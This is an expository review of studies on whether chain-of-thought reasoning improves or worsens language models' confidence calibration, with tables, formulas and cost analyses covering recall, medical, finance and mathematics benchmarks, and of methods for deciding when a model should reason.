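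The best test of this explanation is *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), which ran four vision-language models, which take an image along with the text, on four datasets, with and without an instruction to reason first. It computed the ECE for three kinds of confidence: the probability of the answer tokens, the vote share over ten samples, and the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was right. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

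| Source of confidence | ECE, direct | ECE, reasoning | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3 of 16 |
| Vote share, 10 samples | 0.34 | 0.24 | 16 of 16 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 of 16 |

Reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer-token probability in 13 of the 16 combinations and improved that of the vote share in all 16, as expected from the averaging argument. But on average, the vote share after reasoning was hardly better calibrated than the token probability of a single direct answer, even though it required ten chains of thought.

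One dataset, OK-VQA, comes close to testing recall, because its questions need knowledge that is not in the picture, such as what sort of vehicle uses the object shown. On this dataset, reasoning lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 11 points and worsened the calibration of both their answer tokens and their "yes" probability. The calibration of the vote share improved slightly, but every model's direct token probability was still better calibrated than its vote share over ten chains, although the two were practically tied for Gemma 3 4B.

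Sampling settings may account for some of the improvement in vote share. For two of the models, Welch and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. With this setting, a model that gives its direct answer a probability of 0.85 produces that answer in all ten samples, for a vote share of 1.0. Direct vote shares would therefore be too high. A chain of thought contains dozens or hundreds of sampled tokens, so the final answers can vary more.

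Welch and colleagues also tested whether stating the answer within the chain of thought causes the overconfidence. They took 3,900 OK-VQA responses in which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, replaced each mention with a blank marker, and recomputed the probability of that answer. They then measured how well this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

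| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 0.498 |
| Complete chain | 0.141 |
| Chain with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Chain with the same number of random words blanked out | 0.210 |

The complete chain eliminated most of the ranking, and blanking out the answer restored nearly all of it. The final answers were the same in all three versions of the chain, so a change in accuracy can't explain the recovery. On a set of visual mathematics problems, blanking out random words did a lot of damage by itself, so the test is harder to interpret there.

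The token probability of an answer was higher when the chain mentioned that answer more often, even when the answer was wrong. Length is not the cause of the higher confidence, since longer chains had lower confidence, probably because models write more about harder questions.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is often the only option with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the model as generating this confidence from the question, its reasoning trace and its answer, so a one-sided chain could inflate the stated number as well as the answer token's probability. But the stated number can also reflect any doubts the model wrote down in the chain, while the answer token only has to match the chain's conclusion.

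Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered a plan to compute calibration error from both stated confidence and token probabilities. They later decided that token probabilities were not a fair measure, because a chain that ends with "therefore the answer should be: C" nearly determines the next token. In the comparison they did publish, covering GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly worse calibrated.

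In early work on stated confidence, Miao Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that models were usually overconfident and that chain-of-thought prompting could help. Some of that help may have come from accuracy alone. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.15, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On recall questions, accuracy hardly rises, so calibration can't improve much this way.

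Telling reasoning models to think step by step makes little difference. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models on five benchmarks, including parts of MMLU. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence, once with a basic prompt and once with an instruction to analyse the question step by step. Accuracy and calibration were about the same under both prompts, presumably because these models reason either way. The models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong.

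Training a model to reason does seem to make its confidence more trustworthy. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. Each model solved the question, thought about how sure it was, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mainly ask for facts without giving answer options. The table shows three of the pairs, with the ordinary model's score first and the reasoning model's second.

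| Pair | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 |

The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in every case, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a higher AUROC in all six comparisons. Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement, because the reasoning models were no more accurate overall and were all less accurate on NonambigQA. Qwen2.5 gave a confidence of either 85% or 95% on more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers, while R1-Distill used a wider range.

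Yoon and colleagues attribute this to habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking. They interrupted one chain at every point and asked the model for its answer and its confidence. The answer was always the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, but the confidence rose when the model recalled that he had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Over many questions, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their chains went on, and ordinary models did not. Removing the backtracking from the chains made calibration worse.

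Yoon and colleagues count 33 wins for the reasoning models in 36 settings. That total needs some caution, because two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical scores in every column, which looks like a copying mistake. Both sides of the comparison reasoned step by step, so it shows that long, self-questioning chains produce better stated confidence than ordinary chains do, but not that ordinary chains do better than direct answers.

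Michael and colleagues found a similar advantage when they asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also stated how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables give the true probability, so the researchers could score each stated confidence exactly. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. Across all six of the study's question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Five of the sets used a chain-of-thought prompt, so this study doesn't compare chain-of-thought with direct answers either.

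### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

Many reasoning models let the user set how long they think. Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, but the results varied by benchmark. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little, while ECE rose much more. This fits the earlier 14-model study of recall, in which longer reasoning sometimes made models more confident in wrong answers.

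The result people usually quote covers only the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On those questions, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 points from low to high effort and Claude's by 2. Accuracy there is zero, so ECE equals the model's average stated confidence. More effort therefore made both models more confident on questions they still got wrong.

That is worrying, but it doesn't mean calibration got worse overall. Suppose more effort raises a model's accuracy by 7 points and its stated confidence on every question by 7 points. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy stays the same, but its ECE rises by 7 points on the questions it always gets wrong. Looking only at those questions leaves out every answer that the extra effort corrected.

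Mei and colleagues also gave a fresh copy of the model the original chain of thought, asked it to look for flaws, and had it state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident. The share of its answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three effort levels on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some test exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and others nobody could answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. The Brier score of GPT-5's stated confidence was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. The gain from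 low to standard effort may be real, but high effort did not improve the score further. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't isolate calibration.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report that longer thinking budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident, in the sense that it overrated how certain climate scientists were. They gave the model statements from climate reports and asked it to guess whether the scientists had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence, so the test doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers. Web search raised accuracy from under 50% to almost 90%, but the reports print the label next to each statement, so the search may have just found it.

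Two other studies provide weaker evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) had models forecast the outcomes of 300 prediction-market questions. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort level had the worst ECE, 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. The study ran GPT-5.2 only at that level, so the gap could just as easily come from the model as from the effort, and forecasting differs from recalling facts. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions and reported an ECE as low as 0.015 with long reasoning. They also reported that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning budget. These results can't both be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

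### Medical questions

The medical evidence is closer to the exam setting, and most of it shows little change in either direction. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, here 90%. A large set means the model is unsure.

The method first needs some questions with known answers. Suppose that on 100 such questions, the probability that the model gives to the right answer is at least 0.15 in 90 cases. The threshold is then about 0.15, and for each new question the set contains every option at or above it. If the model gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.06 and D 0.04, the set is A and B. In the notation that Machcha and colleagues use,

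$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - f(x)_y \le \hat{q} \,\},$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the probability of option $y$ and $\hat{q}$ is 0.85 in this example.

Overconfidence makes this method's answer sets larger, but they still contain the right answer 90% of the time. If reasoning often leaves the right answer with a probability of only 0.005, the threshold has to drop to about 0.005 to maintain that rate. More wrong options then pass the threshold, so the sets grow.

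Machcha and colleagues compared prompts on MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Chain-of-thought prompting had almost no effect on accuracy or set size on MedQA. On AMBOSS, it left accuracy unchanged and made some sets slightly larger. It also did little to make models choose an "abstain" option when offered one. Turning on the thinking mode of Alibaba's Qwen models made the sets slightly smaller and the models slightly less likely to abstain.

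Machcha and colleagues write that they prompted the models to output a single answer token in every condition. If that included the chain-of-thought condition, the models may have written no reasoning, which would explain why the prompt changed so little.

In general, the models were poor at abstaining. When the researchers removed key details from questions, human annotators judged that abstaining was appropriate in 78% of cases. A model abstained in only 13% of those cases.

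*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on questions about radiology images, sampling 20 answers to each question. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. The largest Qwen model, for example, had an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 65%. Chain-of-thought prompting brought little or no improvement in calibration, either for confidence from repeated samples (vote share) or for stated confidence. Welch and colleagues, in contrast, found that reasoning always improved vote share, though the two teams used different images and prompts.

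Correcting the confidence scores afterwards did help. Platt scaling fits a simple curve to a set of questions with known answers and uses it to convert each raw confidence into a more realistic one. It reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. As in the hospital example, though, such rescaling doesn't make wrong answers easier to pick out.

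*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) combines several specialist agents, checks each answer for consistency, and weights the final vote by the results. This improved calibration on MedQA and MedMCQA questions. The test used only questions on which answers disagreed, in sets of 100 and 250, so it gives little evidence about ordinary exam questions. Martinez leaves open whether the resulting confidence is good enough to use in deciding when a doctor should take over.

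### Finance questions

A limited search found no study that compares a model's calibration on finance questions with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Khanmohammadi and colleagues test confidence estimators on FinQA, but they study only reasoning models.

Two finance benchmarks measure calibration but don't make that comparison. *ICBCBench* (2026) tests research agents on financial questions and finds calibration errors above 80% for several of them, including Grok 3's DeepSearch. It interprets this as confidence that is essentially unrelated to correctness, but an error that large means the agents were nearly always sure and nearly always wrong, or close to it. *Op-Fed* (2025) asks models to label sentences from Federal Reserve meetings and state their confidence. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.20 when deciding whether a sentence expressed an opinion, worse than the much smaller GPT-5 nano's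 0.13.

The nearest evidence on finance exam questions comes from MMLU, which includes subjects such as professional accounting and econometrics. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning raised confidence in practically all of the 57 subjects, so it probably does the same in finance. Calibration could still improve or worsen. On calculation questions, accuracy may rise enough to justify the extra confidence, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o across MMLU as a whole. On questions about definitions or ethical rules, where reasoning adds little accuracy, the same increase in confidence would probably make the token probabilities less reliable.

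## When is step-by-step reasoning worth asking for?

Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" raises accuracy on recall questions by only about one percentage point, because the model already reasons without being told. For a model that can answer directly, whether to ask for steps depends on what the extra text costs and what a right answer is worth. Software can decide this for each question, but doing so saves little unless the software can tell which direct answers are wrong.

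### What the instruction adds to a reasoning model

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested eight models for *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked every question 25 times under each of three prompts. One prompt said "Think step by step", one forbade any explanation or thinking, and one added no instruction.

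Compared with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised the average accuracy of all five non-reasoning models, by amounts ranging from 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini (which could be chance) to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three reasoning models benefited much less. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right all 25 times. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 20 such questions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 34, even though its average accuracy rose. This can happen when reasoning helps on hard questions but adds a little randomness on easy ones. If a model's chance of answering an easy question correctly falls from 100% to 97%, its average hardly changes, but its chance of giving 25 right answers in a row falls to 0.97²⁵, or about 47%. The average is more relevant to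 someone who asks once, while the 25-out-of-25 count matters more for a service that has to give every user the same answer.

Ordinary models took 35% to 600% longer to answer with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds per request. Many of the models wrote out some reasoning even when the prompt gave no instruction, so a user who just asks the question may already get much of the benefit.

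GPQA mixes recall with a lot of calculation. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) provides better evidence on recall alone. Ma and Hewitt gave four reasoning models quiz questions from TriviaQA and real Google searches from Natural Questions, without answer options. They compared a neutral prompt with the same prompt plus "think step-by-step", and used MATH, a set of competition problems, for contrast. The table shows two of the models.

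| Model and test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | On, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, MATH | not tested | 90.4% | 91.6% |

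The step-by-step instruction raised recall in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Switching reasoning off lowered the three open models' recall by 6.9 points on average, about nine times the average gain from the instruction.

Ma and Hewitt attribute the small gain to how developers train reasoning models. Training rewards a model when a program can verify its final answer, which is easy for mathematics and code, so the model learns to reason thoroughly on those problems without being told. It gets little practice at searching its memory for a fact, so it stops too early unless prompted to continue. The results for the three open models fit this explanation, since the instruction slightly lowered their MATH scores, but those for GPT-5.2 don't, since it gained more on MATH than on either recall test.

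They then trained GPT-OSS-20B in the same way on TriviaQA, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose by 9.9 points on TriviaQA and by 4.2 on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. This supports the idea that recall is undertrained, but the model did not obviously reason better afterwards. Its chains grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, and it often reached the answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". Its MATH score also rose by 3 points, which would be surprising if the earlier training had already brought out its best mathematical reasoning. Perhaps training on TriviaQA taught it to commit to its best guess.

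The instruction is at least cheap on short factual questions. It lengthened the trained model's chains on TriviaQA by only about 12 tokens.

### What more reasoning costs

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which changes the cost far more than a phrase in the prompt does. Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, gave GPT-5 260 exam questions from a paywalled collection and recorded how many tokens it used. Schmidt (2026), in *ActuBench*, lists the model's price as 1.25 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written. At high effort, GPT-5 read about 133 tokens per question and wrote about 1,137, so each question cost

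$$\frac{133 \times 1.25 + 1137 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0115 \text{ dollars.}$$

| Effort | Right answers, of 260 | Reasoning tokens per question | Dollars per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 247 | 172 | 2.39 |
| Medium | 248 | 437 | 5.04 |
| High | 251 | 1,087 | 11.53 |

Going from low to high effort adds 9.15 dollars per 1,000 questions and about 15 right answers, or roughly 60 cents for each extra right answer. In general, extra reasoning pays when

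$$\text{value of a right answer} > \frac{\text{extra cost per question}}{\text{accuracy gain}} = \frac{0.00915}{4/260} \approx 0.59 \text{ dollars.}$$

By this rule, high effort is worth it for a doctor checking a treatment and probably not for a free revision app. But the gain is only four more correct answers, which could easily be luck. If the true gain is zero, high effort isn't worth the cost, however valuable a right answer is.

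The collection labels 154 of the questions as mainly factual recall and 106 as interpretation or patient management. High effort added one correct answer on the recall questions and three on the others. If both kinds used about the same number of tokens per question, each extra correct answer cost about $1.40 on recall and $0.32 on interpretation or management.

The first few hundred reasoning tokens may matter most. In a trial run on 26 questions, GPT-5 answered 22 correctly at its "minimal" setting, which produced no reasoning tokens, and all 26 at low effort.

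Schmidt found a similar pattern in exam questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. Six models answered 100 multiple-choice questions with and without their thinking mode. Thinking added about 3.5 points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 gained by far the most, rising from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points. Thinking would probably help less on routine questions, because nearly half of the test questions were calculations and Schmidt kept only the half of a larger pool that was hardest for the models.

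Switching models can be a better use of money than adding reasoning. Four models tied for the top score of 98% on the actuarial questions, but the cost of the whole test ranged from about nine cents for GPT-5 mini to more than $1.50 for the most expensive.

### Sorting questions by type

The simplest way to save money is to ask for reasoning only on subjects that involve calculation or formal rules. In Hoshino and colleagues' MMLU results, GPT-4o would have kept about 98% of its 4.6-point gain by reasoning only in the 18 symbolic subjects plus Moral Scenarios and High School Statistics. These 20 subjects contain about 31% of the questions. The estimate is optimistic because the last two subjects were chosen after seeing which ones gained. The equals-sign test can't replace the subject labels, since the sign often appears only after the model has started reasoning.

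When there are no subject labels, a short trial can help. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, let a model begin answering 50 questions from each benchmark, with no instruction about reasoning. For each of the first 64 tokens, they measured the entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain of one:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v).$$

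Reasoning tended to help on benchmarks where entropy fell over those tokens, but not on those where it rose or fluctuated. With one prompt style chosen per benchmark on this basis, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.9% across 15 benchmarks and wrote 113 tokens per question, compared with 60.2% and 252 tokens when it used chain-of-thought prompting throughout.

Sorting questions by type works less well when they have no answer options. Reasoning helped the models Gekhman and colleagues tested even on simple one-fact questions, and it improved GPT-OSS-20B by 15 points on TriviaQA. Skipping reasoning on recall questions is therefore safer for multiple-choice exams than for open questions.

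### Asking the model whether it needs to reason

In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested *selective chain-of-thought*, which they used to tell two small models to decide first whether a medical question required reasoning, and to write out steps only if it did. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting on every question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the change in tokens written.

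| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama, tokens | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | Qwen, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA (Spanish health exams) | −2.9 | +1% | +5.7 | −19% |
| MedQA | −0.6 | −8% | −2.5 | −14% |
| MedMCQA | −1.6 | −3% | +0.2 | −23% |
| PubMedQA | −2.0 | +7% | −0.4 | −47% |

Zhan and colleagues emphasise that the method took 13% to 45% less time and changed accuracy by between −4% and +8.7% in relative terms, but the largest relative loss in their results is 4.4%, for Qwen on MedQA. Qwen's 5.7-point gain on HeadQA amounts to only 14 of 244 questions in a single run with random sampling, so it may be due to chance.

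Most of the reduction in tokens came from Qwen, which generated 23% fewer across the four benchmarks. Llama generated only 3% fewer, so it probably selected step-by-step reasoning for nearly every question. Llama's running time still fell by 13% to 29%, but running time also depends on the hardware and its workload, and Zhan and colleagues consider tokens the steadier measure.

They report no results for direct answering, so we can't tell whether the models chose well. Many models score about the same on MedMCQA with and without reasoning, so always answering directly might have saved nearly all the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

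A fair test of the model's judgement is to compare it with skipping reasoning on the same number of questions at random. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) has the figures to do this for DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, mostly on mathematics and science. On GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 47.5% with reasoning and 19.2% without. When it chose for itself, it skipped reasoning on 41 of the 198 questions and scored 38.9%, which is 17 fewer right answers than with reasoning on every question. Skipping reasoning on 41 questions at random would have lost about 12. The same model did slightly better than random skipping on two sets of mathematics problems, so overall its judgement was not much better than chance.

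Some models, when asked whether they need to think about a question, answer yes nearly every time. In *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026), asking Qwen3 8B this about each of 500 competition problems saved only 4% of the tokens.

### Reasoning only when the direct answer looks doubtful

In the method that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried on MMLU, a model reasons only if its confidence in its direct answer is below a threshold. They compared four measures of that confidence:

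- the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely answers
- perplexity, computed from the probabilities $p_t$ of the $T$ tokens in the answer as $\exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t\bigr)$, which is 1 when the model is certain and higher when it isn't
- the probability of "True" when someone asks the model whether its answer is true or false
- stated confidence, as a number from 0 to 1

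Their seven datasets cover commonsense, corrected MMLU questions, graduate science, school arithmetic, law school admission questions and long puzzles. They used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that required the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning. They tested it on the rest and repeated the process with 100 random splits. The table shows the best measure for each model.

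| Model | Best measure | Questions sent to reasoning | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Margin | 68% | −0.8 | 65 of 483 |
| Qwen3 32B | Probability of "True" | 74% | −1.0 | 171 of 879 |
| Qwen3 8B | Probability of "True" | 91% | −0.7 | 87 of 1,265 |

GPT-OSS-20B skipped 32% of its chains but saved only 13% of its tokens. The skipped chains would have averaged about 200 tokens, and the remaining ones averaged about 610. Questions that a model answers with high confidence often would have had short chains, so the share of questions skipped overstates the saving.

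No measure worked for all three models. The margin was best for GPT-OSS-20B, but for the two Qwen models it sent every question to reasoning, so it saved nothing. Stated confidence sent at least 98.9% of questions to reasoning in every case.

The method is circular. Reasoning can improve accuracy only where the direct answer is wrong, so the software has to know which answers are wrong, and a user who knew that would have less need of the software. Its usefulness depends entirely on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If confidence carried no information, sending a share $r$ of the questions to reasoning would give

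$$\text{accuracy} = (1-r)\,a_{\text{direct}} + r\,a_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

For GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 54.1% directly and 79.9% with reasoning, this comes to 0.32 × 54.1 + 0.68 × 79.9 ≈ 71.7%. With the margin it scored 79.1%, so the confidence signal added about 7 points. The same calculation gives about 3 points for Qwen3 32B and about 1 for Qwen3 8B.

Even the 7 points probably overstate how well the margin would work within a single exam. The pooled questions include school arithmetic, where direct answers are usually wrong, so a measure that only recognised arithmetic would do well. On the corrected MMLU questions, the larger models matched the accuracy of reasoning on every question with far fewer tokens. But if reasoning adds only three points there, skipping it on a random third of the questions would lower accuracy by about one point, so a method could nearly match that accuracy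 without a good signal.

Rescaling the confidence doesn't help because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Measuring confidence after a chain of thought saves nothing because the model has already generated the reasoning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues simulated an ideal signal for when to reason by using reasoning only when the direct answer was wrong. With this signal, the models would have reasoned on 32% to 46% of the questions and scored four to five points higher than if they had always reasoned. Real signals fell far short of this. For Qwen3 8B, 51% of all questions went to reasoning even though the direct answer was correct.

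Low confidence also doesn't mean that reasoning will help. The models got 12% to 16% of the questions wrong both with and without reasoning. For recall, Calderon and colleagues' results suggest why, since thinking recovered a far larger share of the facts that reasoning models had encoded than of those they hadn't. A model may be equally unsure about both kinds of fact.

Xia and colleagues treat the most uncertain questions in the opposite way. In the version of their method that decides question by question, the model answers directly if its entropy is rising and its total entropy is already very high, because they think reasoning is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. Their highest accuracy figures can't show which policy is right, because they used the answer key to choose between the direct and reasoned answers. A confidence threshold in place of the key recovered at most 15% of the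 gain from using the key in three models and made a fourth slightly worse.

Lee and colleagues don't use confidence scores to decide when a model should reason step by step. They sample two direct answers and have the model reason only if the answers disagree. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B's two answers agreed 78% of the time. With this method it scored 88.2%, compared with 85.6% when it always reasoned, and used 35% fewer tokens in total. On harder olympiad problems, the reduction in tokens was only 9%.

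Their tests cover only mathematics and code, and agreement is weaker evidence on a multiple-choice recall question. Two wrong answers to a mathematics problem seldom match by chance, but two random guesses among four options match a quarter of the time. As with vote share, a repeated misconception produces agreement, and the software will accept the wrong answer without any reasoning.
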